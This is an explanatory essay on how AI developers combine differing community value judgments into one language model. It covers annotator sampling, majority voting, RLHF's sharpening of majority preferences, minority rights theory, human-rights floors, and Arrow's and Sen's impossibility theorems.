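# Combining local value judgments in one AI model without overriding minorities

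## How do local judgments become a model's behavior, and where can they be lost?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn patterns from text and use them to write new text. One model usually serves people in many countries, who disagree about how it should behave, including which jokes it may tell and how it should advise a grieving family. Developers and governments have begun to collect judgments on such questions from regions, communities and panels of citizens, and to feed them into a single system. This requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgments into one collective result. Developers sometimes choose the rule deliberately, but often it follows from the training method without anyone noticing. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups decide when their members disagree, provides most of the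 tools for distinguishing between these rules.

### Training a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of building such a system. In pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, until it has learned a broad range of patterns and information. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical images. When the examples come from one country, language or region, this is called regional fine-tuning.

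Preference training, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a model using people's comparisons of its answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. People called annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then use these choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores any answer, including answers nobody has judged. Further training pushes the language model toward answers that score well. The reward model gives each answer only one score, so it has to combine annotators' judgments even where they conflict.

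A constitution is a written list of principles for training or judging a model's answers. Another model often does the judging in place of some human annotators. Halpern and colleagues note that people must still agree on the principles and decide what happens when two conflict. A few developers have asked members of the public to help write the list.

The system prompt comes last. It contains instructions that the deployer, a company or public body, places before every conversation to steer the model without retraining it. The model's default is what it does when neither the user nor the deployer has asked for anything else.

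### Imposition and omission

Suppose a man whose father died this morning asks a chatbot how soon the funeral should be. Many Muslim and Jewish families try to hold the burial within a day or so. In much of northern Europe, waiting two weeks or more is normal.

The chatbot might tell him to take a fortnight, since relatives need time to travel and there is no reason to rush. If his family regards delay as a wrong done to the dead, that answer is an imposition, meaning the model applies one group's norm to people who reject it. Or it might tell him that customs vary and that he should speak to a funeral director when he feels ready. That answer forces no custom on him, but it doesn't tell him whom to ring tonight, which he needed to know. This is omission, where the model leaves out a norm or need specific to one group because other groups do not share it.

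The two losses should be explained separately because fixing one can cause the other. Blander answers impose less but omit more. An answer that guesses a custom from the user's name or language omits less, but it imposes that custom whenever the guess is wrong. Both losses are worst for a minority context, meaning a community or setting that the common answer fits badly because its norms differ from those of most people consulted.

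### Choosing whom to ask

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) map the points in development where a collective decision arises, from whether to build a system at all, through data and labels, to its behavior in use. They observe that a small number of people currently make many of these choices centrally. A judgment such as "bury him by tomorrow" must pass through six steps before it shapes the model's behavior, and the first is choosing whom to ask.

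Some of this choice is unintentional. Pretraining text comes largely from the web. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an active minority writes most web content, and that Western, educated and rich populations are overrepresented in that minority. Quality filters then narrow the text further. Those trained on Wikipedia and similar sources favor writing from wealthy, urban areas, and some common filtering methods screen out minority dialects.

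When developers deliberately collect judgments, they may ask very few people. Peking University used 28 internal annotators to build PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. If 28 people were drawn at random from a population in which one person in fifty belonged to some community, there would be about a 57% chance that none of them came from that community. Recruiting more people does not help much if the volunteers are unrepresentative. More than 13,000 people contributed to OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced dataset, but 89.1% of the annotators identified as male.

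A community's judgments can be lost when preference data is collected, because nobody asks its members. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this has happened with a commercial model. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that Google's reports on its Gemini models mention considering gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data work, but do not indicate that this includes preference data or how much preference data Google collected.

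### Choosing what to ask

People in a preference study choose among the answers on the screen, so they cannot choose an answer that no model drafted. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give an example close to the burial question, in which a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model seldom produces the religious reply, the data will rarely show that anyone prefers it.

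Their study, run largely at Meta, tested how far this happens. It surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had curated to span a range of values. Separately, 21 models answered the same prompts freely. People in every country spread widely between traditional and secular preferences. The models' English answers clustered at the secular, self-expressive end and matched only 41% of human preferences. When the researchers generated sets of four candidate answers in the usual way, just 15% of the sets included a traditional answer. A one-sentence instruction asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%, so the models could already write such answers.

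Even when people have a full range of answers to choose from, their choices give limited information about their views. Choosing between two answers loses the nuance in a person's view, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues, and tends to favor the more assertive answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that, with one comparison per person, a population that does not care looks the same as one split evenly between two strong convictions. A family that would be horrified by a late burial and a family that mildly prefers an early one each contribute a single choice, which doesn't record how strongly they feel.

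### Grouping the answers

Someone then has to group the answers, and country is the convenient choice. Most work comparing models' values with people's has grouped people this way, according to Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They scored, from 0 to 1, how close the answers of each of 50,116 European Social Survey respondents came to those of ten models.

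Swedes fitted the models best and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.09, and adjusting for each country's social make-up barely shrank the differences between countries. Muslims across the survey also scored 0.035 below the average, the lowest of any social group, and people who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored 0.01 below it. These gaps are modest. Perhaps more important, country and fifteen social traits together explained only 28% to 43% of the differences between individuals, depending on the model. The rest, some of it surely noise, is variation among people who share the same country and traits.

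Internal minorities disappear at this step. These are smaller groups within a region or community whose members may disagree with its majority. Once a spreadsheet entry is "Sweden: no hurry", any different judgment from Swedish Muslims has been lost before anyone votes.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, show how a national average can hide the loss of minority views. They had ten models answer World Values Survey questions as if for particular countries, and compared the answers with those of real respondents. On religious values, in five ethnically mixed countries, the models' consensus answer matched the human one on every question after rounding. Yet a single shared pattern accounted for about 17 percentage points more of the variation among the models than among the people. A check of average answers alone would have missed that the models had lost much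 of the dissent on religious values. On happiness and well-being, however, the models agreed with one another less than people did.

### Combining the answers

When annotators disagree about a label, teams usually take a majority vote. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) traces this habit partly to annotation platforms that allowed only one label per item, a convention that later systems inherited. Quality checks reinforce the habit because teams can raise their agreement scores by removing annotators who disagree with the rest, as *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out in a review of the practice.

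Only some disagreement between annotators is error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes: an annotator may have misunderstood the task, the written policy may be vague, or people may hold different values. Better training fixes the first problem and clearer wording fixes the second, but the third calls for deliberation about whose view should count. A majority vote treats all three the same way. In DICES, a set of human safety ratings, the researchers found systematic differences between demographic groups in what they treated as unsafe, including concerns that a majority vote would obscure.

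The vote can also be consistently wrong about statements aimed at a particular group. According to earlier work cited in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), this may happen when members of that group are a minority of the annotators, because the same larger group keeps outvoting them.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent preference-training systems reduce people's comparisons of answers to majority labels before fitting the reward model. Without that step, standard reward modeling under ideal conditions ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

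### Training the result in

A minority that survives the count can still disappear in training. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this for the standard method. Suppose a share p of people prefer one answer to another. The reward model learns a gap between the two scores equal to the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Training divides that gap by a constant, β, which sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at the start, the odds of the preferred answer end up at

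(p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula raises the odds to the tenth power. An 80 to 20 split, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes roughly a million to one, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. A 55 to 45 split becomes about 88 to 12.

These figures describe the ideal end point of training, which real runs only approximate. Slocum and colleagues note that sharpening is useful where disagreement is mostly random error, because giving extra weight to the majority reduces that error. But the formula does not distinguish random error from real differences in values, so one person in five can end up almost never seeing their preferred answer, even though nobody chose that outcome.

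### Deploying the model

People use the finished model in places its annotators never thought about. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, put the same twelve questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in six European languages, with no system prompt. One asked for meaningful ways to honor an elderly relative who had died. The Romanian answers were fluent and sensible but never mentioned the parastas (an Orthodox memorial service), pomană (giving alms or food for the dead) or coliva (boiled wheat served in their memory). The same model could produce local detail in at least some settings, since it gave the number of a national crisis line when asked in German about emotional support.

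This is a case of omission, though the evidence comes from one model and one expert assessor. A group that is a minority among chatbot users worldwide can also be a majority in its own country, as Orthodox Christians are in Romania. Adding Orthodox funeral rites to every Romanian answer wouldn't solve the problem, because Romanian Baptists and atheists would then get rites they don't practice.

*CultureConverse* (2026), a set of simulated conversations for testing models in East and Southeast Asia, illustrates what better help involves. In one scenario, a young Chinese Singaporean woman must handle the rites for the seventh day after a death while working night shifts. A good answer offers a short schedule that fits around her shifts and suggests which tasks relatives could take on. An answer fails if it advises her to skip the rites or lie to her employer. The model has to use what she has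 said about her week as well as general knowledge of Chinese mourning customs.

### A worked example

Suppose three communities share one model, with 55% of the people in A, 35% in B and 10% in C. The developer must choose a default answer to the burial question from three candidates. Answer M follows A's custom and advises waiting a week or two. Answer N is neutral, saying that customs vary and mentioning funeral directors. Answer L follows C's custom, burial within a day, and explains how to arrange it. Everyone marks each answer as acceptable or not.

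| Answer | A (55%) | B (35%) | C (10%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, A's custom | 95% | 30% | 10% | 64% |
| N, neutral | 75% | 85% | 50% | 76% |
| L, C's custom | 20% | 60% | 95% | 42% |

The overall figure weights each community by its size, so N's is 0.55 × 75 + 0.35 × 85 + 0.10 × 50 = 76. N wins, and it is better than M in one respect, because M would have imposed A's custom on a community where nine people in ten reject it.

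Half of C nonetheless rejects N. Those families are harmed by what the advice omits. They follow it, ring the funeral director after the weekend, and find that the time for a proper burial has passed. The overall approval rate doesn't reflect this harm. Of the 24% of people who reject N, more than half belong to A, because A is so large, and only about a fifth belong to C. If every member of C rejected N, N's overall approval would fall to 71%, and it would still win.

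## Which local differences deserve protection, and which do not?

Community C lost the vote on burial advice, but losing a vote doesn't prove that the winners did anything wrong. Majorities have a claim to decide, because when a question needs a single answer, following the larger group leaves fewer people under a rule they rejected. Anyone who argues that C deserves protection has to explain which questions a majority lacks authority over, and why. They also have to decide what happens when C mistreats some of its own members.

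Counting opinions can't settle which local differences deserve protection. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a study of how alignment researchers define desirable behavior, separates describing a population's norms from endorsing them as targets for a model. For instance, comparing Claude's answers with world survey data can measure a gap between the model and the public, but it can't show whether anyone should close it.

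### How a majority can wrong a minority

In *Democracy in America* (1835), Alexis de Tocqueville argued that a majority with absolute power may wrong its opponents, just as one man may, because people do not change character by joining together. He asked where a wronged American could go for help when the majority formed public opinion, chose the legislature and filled the juries. He did not think such abuse was frequent in America, but he saw no reliable safeguard against it.

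John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), thought the word "self-government" misleading, because in practice each person lives under the government of all the rest. He considered the pressure of prevailing opinion worse than many kinds of political oppression because, although it seldom carries severe penalties, it reaches into the details of daily life and "leaves fewer means of escape".

A chatbot's default is more like this pressure than like a law. Nobody fines the grieving man for ignoring its advice, and he can still call his imam. But the advice reaches him at home on the day his father died, and everyone else who asks gets much the same answer.

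### Losing every vote

Majority rule is easier to accept when majorities change. Tocqueville observed that American parties respected the majority's rights because each hoped to exercise those rights one day. By contrast, he noted, a minority such as an aristocracy could join the majority only by giving up what was in dispute.

In *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, the American legal scholar Lani Guinier made a similar point about elections. Defenders of winner-takes-all voting assume that officials will look after the people who voted against them. Guinier replied that where the same majority wins in every district, the other 49% can only hope that the winners follow the golden rule.

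A talk in the archive of the Ann Arbor District Library describes Phillips County, Arkansas, where Black residents were a majority of the population but a minority of registered voters. Candidates for every countywide office needed a majority of the vote to win. Black residents told lawyers from the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, that they had the right to vote but their votes didn't count.

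The philosopher Thomas Christiano distinguishes tyranny from the problem of a persistent minority, a group that always loses. Such a group can suffer even under a well-meaning majority, because the two never agree on what good treatment is. In the burial example, many members of A may have approved the neutral answer out of respect for C. If C also loses on mourning food, prayers and visits to the grave, its members get a model that is polite but rarely useful to them.

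One lost question is weak evidence of this. But if C had an even chance on each of twenty unrelated questions, it would lose all twenty only about once in a million times, so losing all twenty points to a lasting division.

Persistent losing alone doesn't earn a group protection. It depends partly on what the group keeps losing. People who think vaccines cause autism rightly lose every vote on medical advice. Guinier was also cautious about remedies. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's review of her book *The Tyranny of the Majority*, she supports policing a legislature's voting rules only in "unusual circumstances", in which a majority consistently rigs the process to exclude a minority.

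### Protecting groups, and protecting people from groups

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, made the best-known case for group-specific protection in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argues that people choose how to live from the options their culture makes available and meaningful to them. A state cannot be neutral between cultures, since it has to run its schools in some language and close its offices on some group's holidays. The majority's culture therefore gets state support by default. Kymlicka concludes that treating minorities as equals may require special rights, such as exemptions from general laws, guaranteed legislative seats or a measure of self-government.

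Similarly, a language model learns Community A's customs without special effort because they fill the training text. Community C gets comparable help only if somebody arranges it.

Susan Moller Okin's *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) raises the objection that a group like C has its own majority. Many cultural norms concern marriage, children and the home, where women often have the least power and outsiders see the least. The people who speak for a group are often its older men, so a right given to the group may strengthen these men's power over its women.

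Leslie Green, a legal philosopher, argued more generally in "Internal Minorities and Their Rights" (1994) that an internal minority has to contend with its own community as well as the wider society. John C. Calhoun's proposal to give each major interest in the United States a veto over national decisions is an extreme case. He was defending the slaveholding states, and the veto would have protected them from the national majority while leaving the people they enslaved with no protection. An essay published by Common Cause, a US campaign group, places Calhoun beside Guinier among those who struggled with the tension between majorities and minorities, though their motives differed greatly.

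Suppose the developer asks a council of elders to write down C's norms, and the model then gives their version to every user from C. This protects the community from A, but it leaves less protection for a daughter in C who wants to arrange her mother's funeral differently, because she now hears the elders' view from the model as well as from the elders. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, describes the same risk when a model reproduces a country's supposed dominant norm.

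Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of claim. External protections shield a group from decisions made by the wider society, and he supports them. Internal restrictions limit members' freedom to question or revise their traditions, and he generally rejects them. But the same norm can both protect a group and restrict its members. "A daughter should ask her father first" is useful information for an outsider invited to a wedding, but it puts pressure on the daughter when the model says it to her.

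### Three tests for legitimate variation

These arguments suggest three tests for a local norm: what effects it has, how free the people living under it are, and whether it stays above a floor that no local preference may override.

One test is whether the matter mainly affects the people who hold the norm. Mill imagined a country whose Muslim majority bans pork for everyone. The majority's disgust is sincere, but he did not count disgust at what other people eat as a harm. He thought the only sound objection to the ban was that the public should not interfere with personal tastes. He extended this principle to advice, which is much of what a chatbot gives. He argued that people who may act as they please at their own risk must also be free to consult one another about what to do.

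Some norms need other people's cooperation. Mill allowed that a law might secure a weekly day of rest, because some people's work forces others to work, but he opposed using the law to forbid Sunday amusements. If a norm burdens outsiders, the community may still follow it in part, but those outsiders get a say. Judging norms by their effects on outsiders also has limits as a guide to group decisions, since Amartya Sen proved that guaranteeing even a small private sphere can conflict with what everyone prefers.

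**Dissent and exit.** Can members disagree openly, or leave? Mill deeply disliked Mormon polygamy, but he said outsiders had no right to suppress it as long as the Mormons attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave freely. Green argues that a right to leave is not enough. Someone who leaves a religion or a culture can lose family, work and much of their sense of who they are, so members also need to be able to dissent while staying.

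For a chatbot, this means that a community member can ask for a different answer and get it. That is easy on a private phone, but harder when the community's own school or employer deploys the model and writes the system prompt.

**Floor.** Does the norm breach a limit that holds everywhere? The other tests work badly for people who cannot object, such as young children, and for people whom a community has punished into silence. A floor protects them even if nobody complains.

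### A custom, a fact and a restriction

Mourning dress is an easy example of a local difference that deserves protection. Families in much of Europe wear black to a funeral, while many Hindu and Chinese families wear white. The choice mainly affects the mourners, a cousin who wears gray usually faces no serious consequences, and nobody's rights depend on the color. A model should recommend the color that fits the family's custom, because recommending black to everyone would impose one custom on all of them, and "something respectful" is too vague to help someone choose what to wear.

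A custom loses its claim to protection when someone is forced to follow it. Some communities expect a widow to stay at home and dress plainly for months. If a widow asks how to observe this custom, the model should explain it properly without lecturing her about her oppression. If she writes that her in-laws have locked the door, the custom no longer deserves protection, because she is not free to dissent and confinement violates almost any plausible minimum standard of treatment. A table of approved and forbidden customs would get one of these cases wrong, because the custom is the same in both.

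A model should not change its account of the facts to match local opinion. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica, and international courts ruled that this was genocide. Many politicians in the Serb-run part of Bosnia deny it. If the model followed regional opinion there, its answer would affect survivors at least as much as the people who deny the genocide, and some of them live in the same town. Local agreement also doesn't change who killed whom. Communities can reasonably differ over whom they commemorate and over some historical judgments. For example, whether the Soviet army liberated Poland in 1945 or began a new occupation depends partly on what one counts as liberty, so a model can give both accounts without changing the dates or the deaths it reports.

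A norm that a wife needs her husband's permission to work or travel shows how easily the effects test can be misused, because the norm looks internal to the community. Its supporters include husbands, while the burden falls on wives, including those who reject it. A wife who leaves may lose her home or custody of her children. The norm also conflicts with the rights to work and to freedom of movement in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

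If a community expects wives to get their husbands' permission to work, the model can help a woman who accepts that norm live by it. It should also help her sister if she asks how to get a job without permission. The community has no right to make the husband's view the model's default answer for every woman in it.

### Grounds for a floor

The floor still needs a justification. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) argues that developers should not simply write down the morality they believe is true. Even if they were right, they could not prove it to everyone, because reasonable people disagree about how to live. Building that morality into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel instead looks for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

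One possible guide is what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principle for different reasons. A Catholic may oppose torture because human life is sacred, and an atheist because it causes suffering. Each society could use its own overlapping consensus to guide its AI systems. Gabriel argues that this would not be enough, because a society may broadly support an oppressive practice, societies that each behave decently can still clash over what is right, and a global technology may not divide neatly into national versions.

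Gabriel's main candidate for a global consensus is human rights. Writers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have defended them, and most people agree that individuals deserve some protection from violence. In Gabriel's view, negative rights, such as a right not to be assaulted, have wide support but give little guidance about what an AI system should actively do, while positive rights, such as a right to health care, give more guidance but have less support.

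A minimum set of negative rights can stop the worst impositions, such as advice that helps a family confine a widow. It does almost nothing to prevent omissions, because none of those rights requires the chatbot to explain the custom of burying the dead within a day.

The consensus is also weaker than it appears. Most countries have ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women, but many attached reservations, some of them on grounds of religious law. Gabriel describes a similar problem with codes of AI ethics. A review of 84 documents found convergence on five principles, including justice and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they mean. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of an overlapping consensus.

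A different approach is to consider which principles people would choose if they did not know their own wealth, religion or place in society. Behind this "veil of ignorance", as Rawls called it, nobody can rig the principles in their own favor. In the experiments in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, people who did not know their own position more often than those who did chose the principle that an AI assistant should help the worst-off member of a group.

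The veil alone does not guarantee this result. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) recalls the economist John Harsanyi's argument that someone who is equally likely to turn out to be anybody, and who maximizes expected benefit, will choose whatever gives the highest average, even if a few people do very badly. In the burial example, both ways of reasoning favor the neutral answer if approval is the only measure, since that answer has the highest approval overall and the highest approval in its least satisfied community. Favoring C would require considering how much each person stands to lose.

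Gabriel later developed his view with Geoffrey Keeling in *A Matter of Principle* (2025). They criticize two common targets for AI: following the user's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both leave too many cases open when several parties are involved, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify a system to the people it affects. They propose instead aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process, an approach they describe as the fair treatment of claims.

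Fairness need not mean treating all claims as equal. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk hosted by the AI & Humanity Lab, builds on Gabriel's earlier work and on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose the default answer could include a sentence saying whom to call tonight if a faith requires burial within a day. Without it, C's families risk losing a proper burial, while including it would take members of A a few seconds to read. On this view, the sentence belongs in the default answer even if most users never need it. A fair-process account can therefore help prevent harmful omissions, which a list of prohibitions does not.

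### Putting the floor before pluralism

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject aggregated preferences as the main target of alignment. They want training to secure a non-negotiable floor first and to adapt to local values only above it. The floor consists of an objective, competence, and three constraints on pursuing it: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A model may not be dishonest to get a better result, for example by exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that a patient keeps taking it.

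Under one proposal, local differences fall into three tiers. The first covers surface matters, such as language, formality and religious holidays, which should vary freely. The second covers real disagreements, such as individual independence against duty to family, where the model should adapt its advice or present the range of reasonable views. The third covers values that violate minimum ethical standards, such as treating bribery as acceptable because it is normal locally. If a law requires the model to leave something out, the model should omit only what the law requires and disclose the omission. If a law demands a false statement, the preferred response is to refuse to discuss the topic, provided the law permits silence.

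Kazeev and Phan base their case on what large populations believe. About 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and 67 countries criminalize consensual same-sex activity. A model that follows local majorities would have to accommodate such views, so a model that refuses to is already applying a minimum standard. Kazeev and Phan want developers to admit this, and they are persuasive on that point, at least about defaults. Developers do set such limits, as OpenAI does with its red lines for localized models.

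Some of the evidence doesn't fully support the claims based on it. The count of well over two billion adults comes from adding up the populations of countries where majorities reject homosexuality, so it includes people in those countries who disagree. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say it is common to get a job through *wasta*, or personal connections, but they may hate the practice, so the figure doesn't show that people want a model to help with it.

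A larger gap in the floor is that none of its four parts directly protects anyone from persecution. Lawfulness, as Kazeev and Phan define it, concerns whether officials apply rules predictably, and a state can enforce a cruel law predictably. Competence might rule out advice to hit a child, given the evidence of harm, but Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine which outcome counts, and the parent's goal may be obedience. They say that separate safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain. Much of the protection that internal minorities need would then come from those limits, which the argument for the floor does not justify. Human rights are explicitly about the person they protect, so they are a better starting point here, even though there is less agreement on them.

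### Whoever writes the floor has a culture

Kazeev and Phan address the objection that their floor is a Western, post-Enlightenment package presented as neutral. They associate this objection with work on "situated" alignment, including Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*. They concede that any defense of a floor comes from within some tradition, but reply that each part of theirs is judged by something other than popularity. For example, accuracy is judged against reality, and competence by results. They say gender roles have no such external standard.

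The reply works well for Srebrenica, where graves and DNA settle much of the question whatever the local majority thinks, but badly for the wife who needs her husband's permission to work. Kazeev and Phan place a value in the adaptable middle tier when no external standard makes one side clearly correct and neither side breaks the floor. If gender roles have no external standard, the husband's rule seems to belong in that tier, at least where the law enforces it predictably. Yet they object to models that reproduce a population's misogyny. To exclude the husband's rule, they would need a moral premise, such as the equal standing of women, and it would be more honest to state and defend that premise.

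Neuman makes a related criticism of models that already use the language of rights, inclusion and tolerance. Those values may be defensible, but calling the models unbiased makes one morality, shaped by a particular history, the standard for judging all others. He also cites the philosopher Iris Marion Young's argument that ideals of impartiality can let a dominant group present its own standpoint as universal. Kazeev and Phan give a small example, perhaps as a joke. They would let date formats and dietary defaults follow local custom but would not allow imperial units, which they call "an offense against science and common sense".

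However, a principle's origin does not make it wrong. If it did, the elders' norms would also be wrong, since they too come from particular people with particular interests. A developer who treats every limit as foreign interference does nothing to help the daughter in C. The objection does justify keeping the floor short and giving reasons for it that people outside the developer's culture can examine and dispute.

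Even a short list of minimum protections leaves room for local judgment. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine how they should be applied. He cites findings that in a substantial portion of preference data, principles conflict or favor neither answer. An annotator cannot tell from "no persecution" alone whether a joke about a sect counts, or whether a strict father is abusive. People who know the sect or the family's community may judge better than a distant safety team, but they may also have the most reason to excuse what happens there.

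Kazeev and Phan propose publishing each version of the floor with its rationale and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. This proposal is closer to Gabriel and Keeling's position than Kazeev and Phan's attack on preferences might suggest. But Kazeev and Phan argue that a fair process is not enough, because it may endorse values that break the floor if most participants hold them. Gabriel and Keeling worry that people have little reason to accept limits that nobody has justified to them. A developer can partly address both concerns by fixing a few protections before consultation and letting people challenge how they are worded and applied. The widow's in-laws could then influence how the model explains mourning, but not whether it helps her get out of the house.

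## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

A floor rules out some answers before anyone votes, but communities still disagree about the rest, and somebody has to combine their judgments. Since the 1950s, economists and philosophers have proved that no rule for doing this can have every property one might want, because certain reasonable-sounding requirements contradict one another. Some writers treat these impossibility theorems as proof that no AI model can be fair to everyone, but the theorems don't establish that, and none of them shows that a small group has to lose.

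### A majority that goes in circles

Of the three answers to the burial question, M advises waiting a week or two, N says that customs vary, and L explains how to arrange a burial within a day. Suppose three annotators rank these answers.

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | N | L |
| 2 | N | L | M |
| 3 | L | M | N |

Annotator 3 has a sensible reason for putting N last. She thinks a family that buries its dead quickly would see at once that M is wrong for them and ask again, but might miss the deadline if they were given N.

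Annotators 1 and 3 prefer M to N, annotators 1 and 2 prefer N to L, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer L to M. Whichever answer the developer picks, two of the three annotators prefer the same alternative. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each annotator's ranking is coherent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, now called a Condorcet cycle, in 1785.

A reward model cannot reproduce a cycle in the majority's preferences, because it gives each answer a number. If M scores higher than N, and N higher than L, then M also scores higher than L. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that some set of scores matches the majority's preferences whenever those preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that with three or more annotators, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers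 grows.

That second result assumes that people draw their rankings at random, with some answers more appealing than others. Real annotators share religions and habits, so their rankings cluster, and clustering can prevent cycles. When there are many answers, a cycle may also involve only bad ones that no developer would use. But under the same assumption, the chance that some answer beats all the others also falls toward zero as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of that number.

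### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a better rule than majority voting would avoid the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, asked what any rule for combining rankings could achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy’s *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for any combination of rankings that people might hold.
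- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, the collective ranking does too.
- **Nondictatorship:** there is no one person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else thinks.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of two answers depends only on how people rank those two.

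Arrow proved that when there are three or more answers, no rule meets all five conditions.

To see why, suppose a rule treats all annotators alike and all answers alike. Because of independence, it must settle M against N using only who prefers which, and in the table above that split is two to one. The other two pairs also split two to one, so the rule must settle all three in the same way. Letting the larger side win each time produces the cycle, and letting the smaller side win produces the same cycle in reverse.

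Calling every two-to-one split a tie doesn't help. Suppose two annotators rank the answers M, N, L and the third ranks them N, L, M. M would then tie with both N and L, so N and L would have to tie, even though all three prefer N to L. Arrow's full proof also covers rules that treat people unequally.

Most practical rules give up independence. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe this as the general lesson of the theorem in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, and note that it leaves many rules to choose from. Their example has 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z. Four voters rank them XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX.

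| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place, one for each second | Z, Y, X |
| Instant runoff | Drops the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes | X, Y, Z |
| Ranked pairs | Compares options in pairs and, in this cycle, drops the narrowest majority | Y, Z, X |

All three rules count every voter equally, and each picks a different winner. The most practical consequence of Arrow's theorem for a developer is that treating people equally does not settle which rule to use. Somebody has to choose one, and that choice can determine what the model does.

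Impossibility theorems like Arrow's apply only loosely to language models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls them suggestive but not decisive for RLHF, because a model has a vast space of possible outputs instead of a short list of candidates, and it changes as more data comes in. Halpern and colleagues add that even if a reward model has the desired properties, the language model trained with it may not.

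Arrow's conditions also say very little about minorities. They exclude a dictator, but nothing in them stops the same 55% from winning every vote.

### Giving each community the final say

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) shows that letting individuals decide their own personal matters can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. The principle is modest: if you want pink walls, you should be able to have them, even if most people would like your walls white. Letting each community decide its own affairs, which seems like an obvious way to protect Community C, relies on a similar principle.

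His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a summary by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which Prude thinks reading it himself is less dangerous. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more.

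| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Sen proved that no rule can handle all possible preferences, respect unanimity, and also give even two people the final say over one private choice each. In his example, a book can be read by Prude, by Lewd, or by nobody. Prude has the final say on whether he or nobody reads it, and he prefers nobody, so "nobody" beats "Prude". Lewd has the final say on whether he or nobody reads it, and he prefers to read it, so "Lewd" beats "nobody". But both men prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd, so "Prude" beats "Lewd", and every option loses to another.

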